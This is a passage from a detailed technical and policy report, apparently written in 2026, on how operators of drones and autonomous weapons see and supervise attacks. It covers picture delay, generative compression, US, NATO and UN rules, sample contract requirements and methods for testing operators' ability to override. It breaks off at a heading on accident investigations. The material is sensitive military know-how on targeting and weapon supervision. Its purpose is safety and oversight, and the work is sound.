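At still lower bit rates, whole objects can change. When *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (2026) pushed existing image codecs below their usual operating range, objects deformed, important ones disappeared and the meaning of a scene changed abruptly. The paper also points out that a generative decoder could, in principle, produce a perfectly realistic image from no data at all. That image would show a different scene, so realism is no evidence that a picture is accurate.

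Enlarging a small part of the example picture carries the same risk. If software enlarges a person from 5 by 5 pixels to 20 by 20, the 400 pixels come from only 25 measurements. A 5 cm feature on a rifle was half a pixel wide in the original, so enhancing that single frame cannot establish whether the feature was there. Software trained mostly on footage of soldiers may be more likely to draw such a feature.

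### Keeping the sensed image available

Any border or label that marks enhanced areas should appear in the picture itself, where the operator is looking. But the pilots who aimed for the wrong runway also had a visual reminder that the scene was artificial, and they could switch on the sensor image at any time. So marking enhanced areas and offering optional access to the unenhanced picture are weak safeguards on their own. A safer design would show the unenhanced picture by default and require the operator to view it before approving an attack.

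This is easy with enhancement at the control station, because the station already has the picture that arrived over the link. With a generative codec, the station never receives the original, so the aircraft has to keep it and send the relevant part on request. The 200 by 200 pixel close-up takes only 32 ms to send, but the request and reply add about 1.5 s on the normal link. The example operator would then need 9.0 s of the 10 s window. On the poor link, where reconstruction is most tempting, the operator is too late even without a request. The aircraft should therefore send a close-up from the sensor with every alert, so it is on the screen when the operator starts to decide.

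## What rules and standards require of the operator's display

Whether a supplier has to send a close-up image depends mostly on the contract. The main policies on autonomous weapons require that people be able to exercise judgment, but let each programme decide how sharp and how recent the picture must be.

### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions are theirs and which are the system's. It must also provide transparent feedback on system status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2012 version had almost the same clause, with "traceable" in place of "transparent". Neither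 version mentions how old the displayed picture is, so a contract should state that system status includes the picture's age.

The directive comes closest to limiting display delay in its rule on engagements. A system must complete an engagement within a timeframe and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The rule doesn't limit how old the operator's picture can be, but a buyer can add a maximum age to the conditions for an engagement. The example aircraft would then have to end the engagement or get operator input whenever its video exceeded that age.

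A supplier cannot treat a bad communications link as outside its responsibility, because the directive's definition of failure includes any loss of intended function, and its list of possible causes includes jamming, degraded communications and faulty interaction between people and machines.

Before fielding, senior officials must verify that tests have shown that the interface, training and procedures allow appropriate human judgment. The tests must use realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures. Later changes also need testing to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. A new codec or a longer receiver buffer should count as such a change, because it alters what the operator sees and when. The directive also requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a system that do not use AI.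 Those parts would include most of the video link and the screen, but the directive contains no figures for them.

The example aircraft needs senior review because it has a human-on-the-loop mode. Three officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waived the review for urgent military need. A version with only the human-in-the-loop mode would be exempt. A supervised system that defends a base or a crewed ship against incoming drones would also be exempt, although its operator may have the least time to intervene. The interface and testing rules still apply to both exempt systems. Those rules do not apply to unarmed platforms, so they may not cover a surveillance drone's display even when a weapon relies on the drone's video.

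### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. No updated text appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it, so it is unclear whether the interface rules have changed.

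The memorandum favours faster adoption of AI but requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to defence secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the revision shortened testing or restricted operators' judgment. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the senator wanted answers by 26 June. A defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the bill does not specify what human judgment would involve.

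CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. A contract should therefore cite it by date, or the buyer and supplier may work to different editions. Many programmes may write their requirements while the rules are changing. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan for a new US command for uncrewed systems to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

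Someone also has to check that a written rule is being followed. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The survey concerned separate guidelines on responsible AI, but Directive 3000.09 also requires monitoring. Without monitoring, nobody may notice that a display that passed its trial on one link now runs over a slower one.

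### The 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. The document is not public, but Bloomberg reviewed it in a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, but warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

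In response, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, while the doctrine describes a possible future, so both can be true. But the statement does not define which decisions are critical.

In a human-on-the-loop system, the AI starts attacks while a person monitors it, so a frozen display would not delay an attack unless the designers had added a safeguard.

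### British, NATO and UN texts

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits in advance, which can be done without a live picture. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI call for appropriate interaction between people and machines, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither document gives a figure for delay or image quality.

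The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the treaty's expert group agreed on elements of a possible instrument and then adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) gives the number of countries as 128 and reports that the text was not yet public.

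In a late draft of the text countries were negotiating, only a human can change the system's targets and mission limits, and people can deactivate or neutralise the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed both points. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The later wording was "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece accepted this wording because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. In another transcript, Türkiye said the phrase should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of use. On that reading, as under the British policy, a weapon could comply without sending its operator any video during the attack.

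In another United Nations transcript, Australia asked the group to restore the word "realistic" to a clause on simulations. The word matters for displays because testers would learn little from a simulation with perfect, instant video about how operators perform over a satellite link.

None of these provisions sets a numerical requirement, and binding ones are some way off. In November 2026, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal status open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected.

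Existing law applies to the display only indirectly. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A remote operator's ability to recognize this depends on the picture, but the article sets no standard for picture quality. The United States has not ratified the protocol.

### What the technical standards cover

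STANAG 4609 is NATO's standard for digital video from sensors, and the Motion Imagery Standards Profile is its US counterpart. They specify how to compress and package video so that one country's control station can open another's feed. They also define the metadata sent with the video, such as the aircraft's position, the camera's direction and a timestamp in microseconds.

If the clocks are synchronised, a control station can calculate the picture's age from its timestamp. But these compatibility standards do not cap the delay between the sensor and the operator's screen. A feed can conform to STANAG 4609 and still be ten seconds old, or so heavily compressed that the operator can't tell a van from a truck. Buyers can specify the detail they need using the Motion Imagery Standards Board's interpretability scale, but they have to choose the level themselves.

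Buyers also have to choose between synchronous and asynchronous metadata. Synchronous metadata carry timing that ties them to particular video frames, while asynchronous metadata are only loosely aligned with the video. A buyer who wants the target box to appear on the right car should ask for synchronous metadata.

The 1999 edition of the US military's human-engineering standard, MIL-STD-1472F, recommends that a complex shape an operator has to tell apart from other complex shapes cover at least 20 arcminutes at the eye and at least 10 lines of the picture. On a 24-inch screen 70 cm away, the example car is 18 pixels wide and covers 25 arcminutes, so it meets both minimums. A person is 5 pixels wide and covers 7 arcminutes, so meets neither. Enlarging the picture would fix the angle but not the number of lines. Even meeting both minimums does not guarantee identification, which took about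 26 lines for some vehicles seen from above.

The same edition limits a computer's response time, for example to 0.1 s for acknowledging a key press and 2 s for answering a simple query. These limits apply to the control station, not to the data link. In the example, the stop key could light up within 0.1 s, but the operator would not see the aircraft respond until 1.5 s after pressing the key. The display should therefore show separately that the station has sent the command and that the aircraft has received it. Two editions have followed, MIL-STD-1472G in 2012 and MIL-STD-1472H in 2020, so a new contract should use the figures in the current edition.

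### Turning a vague phrase into a testable requirement

A requirement for "near-real-time, high-quality video" is hard to test on either count. An older edition of the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defined near real time as delayed by the time needed for communication and automatic processing, and added that this implies no significant delay. A supplier could defend almost any delay under that definition, because nearly every stage between the sensor and the screen is either communication or processing.

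The table shows what the buyer could write instead for the example aircraft in human-on-the-loop mode. The figures are illustrative. In a real contract, the danger area would depend on the weapon, and the response times would come from trials.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Task | After each alert, decide whether the marked vehicle is of the ordered type and whether anyone is within 12 m of it. Stop the attack if the vehicle is wrong or anyone is that close. |
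| Targets | Cars, vans and light trucks, parked or moving at up to 20 m/s, including the civilian models most like the target. Adults and children, standing, walking or partly hidden. |
| Conditions | Day and night, busy streets, camera angles from 45 degrees to straight down. The real encoder and satellite link, at 3 Mbit/s with 1% packet loss. Trained operators two hours into a shift. |
| Picture age | At most 1.5 s for 99% of the time in any ten minutes, from light entering the lens to light leaving the operator's screen. |
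| Command delay | At most 1.0 s for 99% of commands, from key press to the aircraft's response. |
| Window | At least 15 s from the alert to the last moment when a stop can work. |
| Accuracy | Operators stop at least 90% of wrong attacks in time, where the mistake is visible from the start, and no more than 10% of correct ones. |
| Limit exceeded | If the frame on the operator's screen is more than 3.0 s old when the aircraft checks, the aircraft holds the attack and tells the operator why. It starts a new 15 s window once the picture recovers. |

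The 15 s window comes from the time budget's assumption that operators notice and decide within 11.7 s in 95% of cases. Adding the 3.0 s delay the aircraft tolerates gives 14.7 s.

The aircraft can check the 3.0 s limit with its own clock. Five times a second, the control station reports the number of the frame on the operator's screen, and the aircraft subtracts that frame's capture time from the current time. On the normal link, the result is between 1.5 and 1.7 s, which includes the picture delay, the command delay and the wait for the next report. On the poor link, it is at least 4.5 s, so the aircraft holds the attack. If the reports stop arriving, the result keeps growing and the aircraft also holds the attack. The check shows only that the frame was on the screen, not that the operator was looking at it.

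The contract also needs the two 99% limits. Without them, a supplier could meet the 3.0 s rule with a link so slow that the aircraft held nearly every attack. The ten-minute period prevents a long stretch of good video from hiding a few very bad minutes.

Accuracy needs two figures because an operator who stopped every attack would score 100% on the first, the share of wrong attacks stopped in time. The 90% required for that figure has to account for both wrong attacks that operators miss and stops that come too late. At the longest permitted delay, about 4% of stops would be late, so operators would have to recognise about 94% of wrong attacks to stop 90% in time.

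The example picture would probably fail that test. From directly above, the predicted chance of identifying those vehicles is only 24% at 10 cm per pixel. Reaching 94% would require about 3.5 cm per pixel. That would also raise the predicted chance of detecting a person in a cluttered scene from 50% to 99%. But the picture would cover only 45 m by 25 m, barely more than the danger area, so the operator would have little warning of anyone walking towards that area.

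The requirement lets the supplier solve this in other ways, such as a wide live view with a sharp still beside it. Sending a still of the whole danger area at 3.5 cm per pixel, compressed 10:1, would use the link's full capacity for 0.4 s. Sending it over 2 s instead would leave about 80% of the capacity for live video.

The contract should separately state how late a person can enter the danger area and still be protected. If a pedestrian enters 6 s before the last moment when a stop can work, only about 35% of responses on the normal link would be quick enough to protect them. Even a perfect picture with no delay would leave the operator just 5.5 s to respond, so the buyer may need a weapon that can turn away after launch.

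## Testing displays with operators

Instruments can check parts of the example requirement, such as the picture's age and the command delay. But only an operator trial can show whether people stop 90% of wrong attacks without also stopping more than 10% of correct ones. In such a trial, people perform the supervisor's task while testers vary the display conditions and measure the results.

### Setting up the trial

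Testers should start from a decision the operator must make, such as whether to let the example aircraft attack the marked car. A good rating for the picture does not show that an operator would notice a bystander, although ratings are easier to collect. Goal-directed task analysis lists each decision a user makes and the information it requires. For the example decision, the list would include the type of vehicle, the distance to the nearest person, the picture's age and the time left to stop the attack. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab used this method to design the display for Smart Sensor, a US programme that adds autonomous surveillance software to existing drones. Its staff checked their list with 17 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff at an air base in 2021, and tested later designs with groups of 22 and 33 users elsewhere.

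Participants should come from the units that will use the system and have only the training those units will get. Engineers who built the display already know where to look and what a fault looks like.

Testers then vary delay and quality, both separately and together. For the example, four conditions would be enough:

- normal, with a 1.0 s picture delay and 10 cm per pixel
- late, with 3.0 s and 10 cm
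- coarse, with 1.0 s and 20 cm
- late and coarse, with 3.0 s and 20 cm

Testers can find out whether delay and coarse pictures make each other's effects worse only by testing them together. Suppose operators misjudge 10% of scenes in the normal condition, 15% when the picture is late and 20% when it is coarse. If the two effects simply added up, operators would misjudge 25% when the picture is both late and coarse. A result of 40% would mean that each fault makes the other worse, perhaps because a coarse picture takes longer to judge and the delay has already used up that time.

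The order of conditions matters because people improve with practice and later tire. *US Army Wingman Joint Capability Technology Demonstration (JCTD)* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2019) describes a week of exercises with an armed robotic vehicle. A crew of soldiers scored 519 out of 700 on its first run without ammunition and 672 on its next such run, two days later. If the Army had switched to a new display in between, the display would have seemed to cause the improvement.

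To prevent this, testers can divide the operators into four equal groups and give each a different order.

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Normal | Late | Late and coarse | Coarse |
| B | Late | Coarse | Normal | Late and coarse |
| C | Coarse | Late and coarse | Late | Normal |
| D | Late and coarse | Normal | Coarse | Late |

Each condition appears once in every position and follows every other condition exactly once, so practice and tiredness affect all four about equally. No operator should see the same scene twice, but across the group every scene should appear in every condition, because otherwise a few hard scenes could make a good display look bad.

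In many of the scenes, the right answer should be not to attack. The software might have marked a civilian car that resembles the target, or the right car with a child beside it. A pedestrian might walk into the danger area at the last moment, or the picture might freeze, so that the right answer is to wait. Testers can establish the right answers by filming actors and vehicles that carry satellite positioning receivers.

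Testers should then score each answer against both the frame on the screen and the real scene at the moment the command takes effect, because scoring only against the frame would hide every error caused by delay. An operator who was wrong about the frame either missed something visible or could not make it out. If the operator was right about the frame but wrong about the scene, the cause was delay.

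Operators often experience a different delay from the one testers set, as Chen and colleagues found in their remote surgery experiment. The control station should therefore log missing frames, the picture's age and the number of the frame on the screen at every key press, and testers should analyse the results by the logged values.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

In the example, a hit means stopping or refusing a wrong attack, and a false alarm means stopping or refusing a correct one. Signal detection theory combines the two counts into d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well operators tell wrong attacks from correct ones, however cautious they are:

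d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and −1.28 for 10%. Guessing gives a d′ of zero.

Suppose operators judge 50 wrong attacks and 50 correct ones on a clear display, and the same numbers on a degraded one.

| Display | Hits | False alarms | Calculation | d′ |
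|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 1.28 − (−1.28) | 2.56 |
| Degraded | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.52 − (−0.84) | 1.37 |

Operators could still get 45 hits on the degraded display by being more cautious, but with a d′ of 1.37 they would also stop about 23 of the 50 correct attacks. A supplier who reported only the hits could make the two displays look equally good.

With 50 scenes of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two values of d′ runs from about 0.3 to 2.1. The degraded display is almost certainly worse, but the trial cannot show whether it is slightly or much worse. The interval is also valid only if the answers are independent. If ten operators each gave ten answers per display, the true uncertainty would probably be larger.

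The formula cannot be used when a rate is 0 or 100%, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total number of scenes, so that 50 of 50 becomes 50.5 of 51.

### Time, awareness, workload and confidence

Testers should measure decision time from when the evidence appears on the operator's screen. If they start the clock when the aircraft sends its alert, the measurement includes the picture delay, which is then counted twice in the time budget. They should report the 95th percentile as well as the mean, and state how many people never answered, since leaving them out would make a confusing display look fast. Operators may also answer quickly because they have given up trying to see, so faster decisions are not always better.

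To measure situation awareness, testers can stop a simulated scene without warning, blank the screen and ask questions. "How many people were near the car?" tests perception, "Was the driver waiting for someone?" tests understanding, and "Where will the car be in five seconds?" tests prediction. If the picture is delayed, testers can also ask where the car is now, to find out whether operators allow for the delay. The questions interrupt the task, and operators can learn from them what to watch for, so testers should ask them in separate runs from those that measure decision time.

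The usual workload questionnaire is NASA-TLX, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. A rising score can reveal strain before errors increase. A low score is harder to interpret, because the task may be easy or the operator may have stopped paying attention. Schaefer and colleagues reported that the person driving the Wingman robot often felt underloaded.

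Operators should also state after each answer how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. In the example above, they answer 90 of 100 scenes correctly on the clear display and 75 of 100 on the degraded one. If their average confidence is 88% on both, it roughly matches their accuracy on the clear display but exceeds it by 13 points on the degraded one. That gap is dangerous because an operator who feels sure of a wrong answer will not ask for another look.

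### Testing approval

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends that testers of a human-in-the-loop system concentrate on whether the interface communicates the system's recommendations well enough for people to make informed decisions. For a human-on-the-loop system, it recommends that they also check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and whether people respond effectively.

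An approval trial has to test whether operators accept good proposals and reject bad ones. Simple accuracy can mislead, because if 95% of the software's proposals are correct, an operator who approves everything without looking is right 95% of the time. For a given number of scenes, using equal numbers of good and bad proposals gives the most precise estimate of d′, a measure of how well operators tell the two apart. But operators who notice that half the proposals are bad will check more carefully than they would in service. Testers can therefore run a second, longer session in which bad proposals are as rare as expected in service.

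Some operators should judge the same scenes without seeing the software's recommendation. If people reject a wrong vehicle 90% of the time unaided but only 60% of the time when the software has marked it, the picture is good enough and the recommendation is misleading them, so a sharper camera would not solve the problem.

Operators also need a way to ask for another look, and testers should count those requests separately. If operators could only answer yes or no, they would have to guess when unsure.

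### Testing override

An override trial needs long quiet periods and rare, unannounced errors. Operators should know that the system can make mistakes, but not how many it will make or when. The soldiers in Kelley and colleagues' simulation took about 45 minutes to reach their lower level of performance, so the first error should come after that. Its timing should vary between operators because they may talk to each other afterwards.

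Tests should include some errors that trigger an alert and some that do not, since software cannot warn of a mistake it has not detected. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. For each error, testers should record whether the operator stopped the attack in time, too late or not at all, since a late stop and a missed error need different remedies.

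Rare errors produce small samples. Suppose 60 operators each face one error, and all 60 stop the attack in time. The miss rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate 60 successes in a row would happen by luck nearly once in 20 trials. The upper bound at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049, or 4.9%

Dividing 3 by the number of operators gives nearly the same answer. The next table shows the bound for other results.

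| Errors presented | Missed or stopped too late | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 5 | 20% |

The last row has the same hit rate as the clear display in the d′ example. Operators who stop 45 of 50 wrong attacks score 90%, but their true rate could be as low as 80%. To demonstrate 90% with 95% confidence, a trial could allow no misses in 29 wrong attacks, one in 46 or two in 61. The contract should specify which of these counts as a pass, or the buyer and supplier may disagree about what 90% means.

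These figures hold only if the trials are independent. Six operators who face ten errors each do not provide 60 independent results, because one inattentive operator could cause several misses and operators expect more errors after seeing the first. With one error in each two-hour session, 60 independent results take 120 hours of operators' time, and 299 take about 600. An override trial of practical size can therefore reveal a common failure but not prove that misses are very rare.

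### Recorded video, simulators and field trials

Testers can run these trials in four settings. One is a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which connects the real encoder, decoder and screen to recorded or simulated camera data, usually with equipment that imitates the radio link.

| Setting | What it does well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | Shows everyone the same real events at any bit rate | Operators cannot move the camera or see the effect of a command |
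| Simulator | Stages rare and dangerous events, and responds to commands | Drawn scenes may lack real noise, clutter and blur |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig | Reproduces the real equipment's delays and compression faults | The imitated link may be steadier than the real one |
| Field trial | Includes real weather, vibration and radio conditions | Few events, high cost, and safety rules that limit the task |

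Recorded video lets a tester study delay separately from steering. The tester can note which frame was on the screen when the operator pressed the key, then check what the footage shows when a command would have taken effect, which is 1.5 s later on the example's normal link and 4.5 s later on the poor link. One set of answers can therefore cover several steady delays. The method cannot show how people change their behaviour when they know the picture is old, so a smaller trial with a live delay should follow.

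A simulator can make compression look better than it is. Computer-drawn trees that stand still take far fewer bits to encode than real ones in the wind, which leaves more bits for the target.

Simulators also add their own delay. If a simulator takes 0.3 s to process a command and redraw the scene, and testers add 1.5 s to reproduce the example's round-trip delay, operators experience 1.8 s. Even a "no delay" condition has 0.3 s. Thirtyacre's dogfight figures, for instance, include only the delay added on purpose. Testers should first measure the delay over the whole path with a light and a light sensor, then add only what is needed to reach the intended delay.

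Testers should measure the delay again at the end of a long session. Users of the Wingman simulator complained of joystick lag, and Schaefer and colleagues report that long periods of manual remote control slowed the system, both in the simulator and on the vehicle.

A simulator is valid for comparing displays if it produces the same differences between them as field tests do. Scores may be lower overall in the field, but if a coarse picture doubles errors in the simulator, it should roughly double them in the field. Testers can check this by running a sample of scenes in both settings.

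The Wingman simulator differed from the vehicle in ways that could have spoiled such a comparison. The gunner practised on a gamepad because the real control handle was unavailable. The simulator's software also turned the gun towards a target another crew member had marked, but this feature was switched off on the vehicle. A crew that relied on it in the simulator would have done worse on the range for reasons unrelated to the picture. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires testers to document the hardware and software of their simulations throughout a programme, which makes such differences easier to find.

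### The Wingman soldier event

Wingman paired a crewed command vehicle with a robotic one that carried a remotely operated gun. In October 2018, a crew of four soldiers and a crew of four Marines became the first troops to operate the system, on a range at Fort Benning, Georgia. An engineer drove the command vehicle. The commander and gunner identified targets on video, the commander authorised each engagement, and the gunner pulled the trigger.

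Each run had seven engagements, worth up to 100 points apiece. Evaluators exposed the targets for 50 s and scored the crews on performance, timing and communication.

| Run | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| No ammunition, 22 October | 519 | 477 |
| Live fire, 23 October | 306 | 178 |
| Blanks, 24 October | 655 | 543 |
| No ammunition, 24 October | 672 | 516 |
| No ammunition, 24 October (repeat) | 683 | 601 |
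| No ammunition, 25 October | 677 | 579 |
| Live fire, 25 October | 563 | 327 |

On the last day, both crews did much worse with live ammunition than without it, so the practice runs were a poor guide to live performance. The gun also malfunctioned, so the gap does not measure the display's effect. On 23 October, neither crew fired in three of the seven engagements, which lowered both totals further. Safety rules also required the crews to keep the robot stationary during live fire, although users expected most real engagements to involve shooting on the move.

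Schaefer and colleagues list video or display faults in six of the 14 runs. The soldiers scored at least 97 in both engagements where the gunner's video froze and became choppy. The Marines scored 100 when the commander's display was "super pixellated", but zero in an engagement where the gunner's picture was completely blurred at full zoom.

Those high scores do not show that a frozen or blocky picture is harmless. They all came from runs without live ammunition, in which the commander judged when the crew had hit the target. The fault log also describes the video only in words and does not give delays, frame rates or the length of each freeze, so nobody can tell from it how bad a picture has to be before performance falls.

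The crews' comments were more informative about the display. They wanted larger sensor screens, and the commander wanted to adjust the contrast. When the link failed, the display reported the loss but gave no instructions. Several crew members said that losing contact with the robot reduced their trust in it. The event was meant to collect such comments and did so well, but with two crews and no controlled video conditions, it could not test whether a given picture was good enough.

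*Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* (Wojton, Vickers and colleagues, 2021) is a framework from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the Pentagon. It divides measures into three groups: what the people and machines can do, how they interact during the task, and what results from it. Wojton and colleagues explain that a good score can hide a weakness, because a mission can succeed even if the person or the machine performed poorly. The other may have made up for it, or nothing difficult may have happened.

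For the example aircraft, the results would be the attacks the operator stopped and allowed. Measures of interaction would include whether the operator looked at the live picture before approving, noticed a warning about its age, or stopped the attack without prompting. Wojton and colleagues want such measures to be quantitative, relevant to the mission and, if possible, objective. Eye-tracking and key-press logs fit that description better than asking operators afterwards what they looked at.

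### The Armaments Center studies

More recent Army work has tested crew arrangements and controls, but by the spring of 2025 it had not tested delayed displays. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025) describes studies at the Army's Armaments Center. One compared three crew configurations, recording each person's role and access to monitors, the crew's performance in test scenarios and their NASA-TLX workload ratings. Others examined controllers and asked soldiers to criticise planned menus and displays. The briefing gives no results from the comparison. It lists as future work override functions and the displays needed for targeting under communications delay.

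Mezzacappa's team also chose methods to suit each type of event. It used interviews, surveys and observation at table-top exercises, then added video and audio recordings and performance measurements in force-on-force exercises. This sequence also makes sense for testing displays, because testers can use interviews to find an unreadable symbol before paying for a field trial.

In one survey, 22 soldiers stated how confident an AI system would have to be before they acted on its report of a target, which could be a human, a vehicle or a four-legged robot. In a pilot survey, ten soldiers answered the same question under stricter and looser rules on opening fire. These answers show what soldiers believe they would do, and an approval trial can check them by varying the confidence score on the screen and recording whether a soldier who asked for 90% still approves at 70%.

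Smart Sensor's designers likewise chose display features to help users notice machine errors, but the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Lab's summary includes no measurement of whether users noticed more errors with those features. An override trial run with and without them would show whether users do.

### What Pentagon guidance asks for

Pentagon guidance separates developmental testing, which finds and fixes problems while engineers are still building a system, from operational testing, which checks whether ordinary users can carry out the mission with it. The autonomous systems guidebook, which is advisory, covers developmental testing, as does the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

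The Department of Defense guidebook supports the kind of trial described here on several points. In it, the department warns that surveys of users' opinions are not enough, and that reaction time and accuracy may not capture how people perform in a complex setting. It recommends measuring perception, comprehension and prediction, and accounting for stress, workload and fatigue. It also expects testers to simulate failures, including slow networks. But it concedes that measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are "not yet comprehensive or mature", so testers will not find a ready-made pass mark.

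The manual on operational testing is binding and requires an evaluation of usability, accuracy, response time and how well users can predict and interpret what the system does. It sets no limit on picture delay. It defines workload as the amount of work the system can handle, so a test plan should explicitly add the operator's workload. The manual does not apply to generative AI. The Department of Defense plans to extend it when test procedures mature, but for now a buyer whose display uses a generative codec cannot rely on the manual for a test method.

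The bodies that apply this guidance are changing after a reorganisation in September 2026. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a Pentagon office for unmanned systems as the one to watch for developmental testing and a joint task force for operational testing. The office's leaders wrote in October that performance in competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Those events could be more realistic than laboratory trials. However, a competition that records only destroyed targets would reward an operator who approved everything, so organisers would have to add scenarios where holding fire is correct.

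Independent oversight has shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examines cuts at the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the defence secretary ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, though it was back up to 45 by September 2025. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, partly because some programmes had finished testing or ended. Remaining staff reported gaps in their knowledge of electronic warfare, which includes jamming data links. The auditors described a risk but did not identify any faulty system that had reached troops because of the cuts. Still, a buyer should not assume that an outside office will catch a weak trial.

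### Common faults in trials

Highly practised participants can make a poor display look adequate. Both Wingman crews came from units that train other troops, and all four Marines had deployed on combat operations. *The impact of message quality on entity location and identification performance* (2019), which models two analysts searching a city with two drones, suggests that suitable technology can let a team with little training perform well. Presumably skill can also make up for poor technology, so a trial with experts may not predict how new operators will do. Two Wingman participants also asked for more varied training, because repeating one scenario can build too much confidence. Testers should report results for each operator, including the weakest, and reserve some scenes for testing that nobody has practised on.

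Another common fault is testing over a link that works better than the real one. Laboratory networks rarely lose packets in bursts, and engineers tend to test delay, loss and low bandwidth one at a time. A better method is to record the real link's delay, loss and bandwidth on several flights, including some with a poor link, and replay them in the rig. The replay should keep the original timing, so that faults that occurred together in flight also occur together in the test.

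Average accuracy can hide the effect of display freezes. Suppose the picture freezes for 4 s once every ten minutes, at random. A freeze would overlap a given 10 s decision window only 2.3% of the time, or in about two of every 100 trials. Even if the operator failed both, overall accuracy would fall by only two percentage points. Testers should therefore trigger freezes at critical moments, such as just before a pedestrian appears, and report those trials separately.

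Software changes can also make earlier results outdated. Wingman engineers updated the simulator's display software on 19 October 2018, three days before training began, to match the vehicle. The gunner's display then had trouble communicating with the targeting software, and at first the gunner could not select targets. Schaefer and colleagues report that the team later asked for an earlier deadline for software changes, to leave time for testing.

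Not every update needs a full operator trial. After each one, engineers can repeat the delay measurement and the bar-target test, and replay a fixed set of recorded scenes through the new software. Operators should repeat at least the affected scenes if the picture is later or less detailed than in the original trial, or if the layout, warnings or target markings have changed. DoD Manual 5000.101 requires programme managers to set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and these conditions could serve as such criteria.

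A Pentagon instruction from September 2026 would tie operational evaluations to the automated process that releases new software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. That could make it routine to retest delay, dropped frames and image detail, which a computer can measure overnight. Override trials are harder to automate because each result needs a person who has watched for an hour or more without knowing an error is coming.

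## What accident investigations say about pictures and delay

Operator trials use staged mistakes, whereas investigations of real attacks show how crews and commanders used sensor pictures under pressure and why some attacks hit the wrong people. The picture may have lacked detail, arrived late, or never arrived. People may also have misread a clear picture or relied on outdated information from another source. Several of these can contribute to one attack.

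People decided what to strike in every attack described here. None of these cases involved a supervisor failing to stop an attack that software had started, so they apply to supervising autonomous systems only by analogy.

### Too little detail: Uruzgan and Sangin

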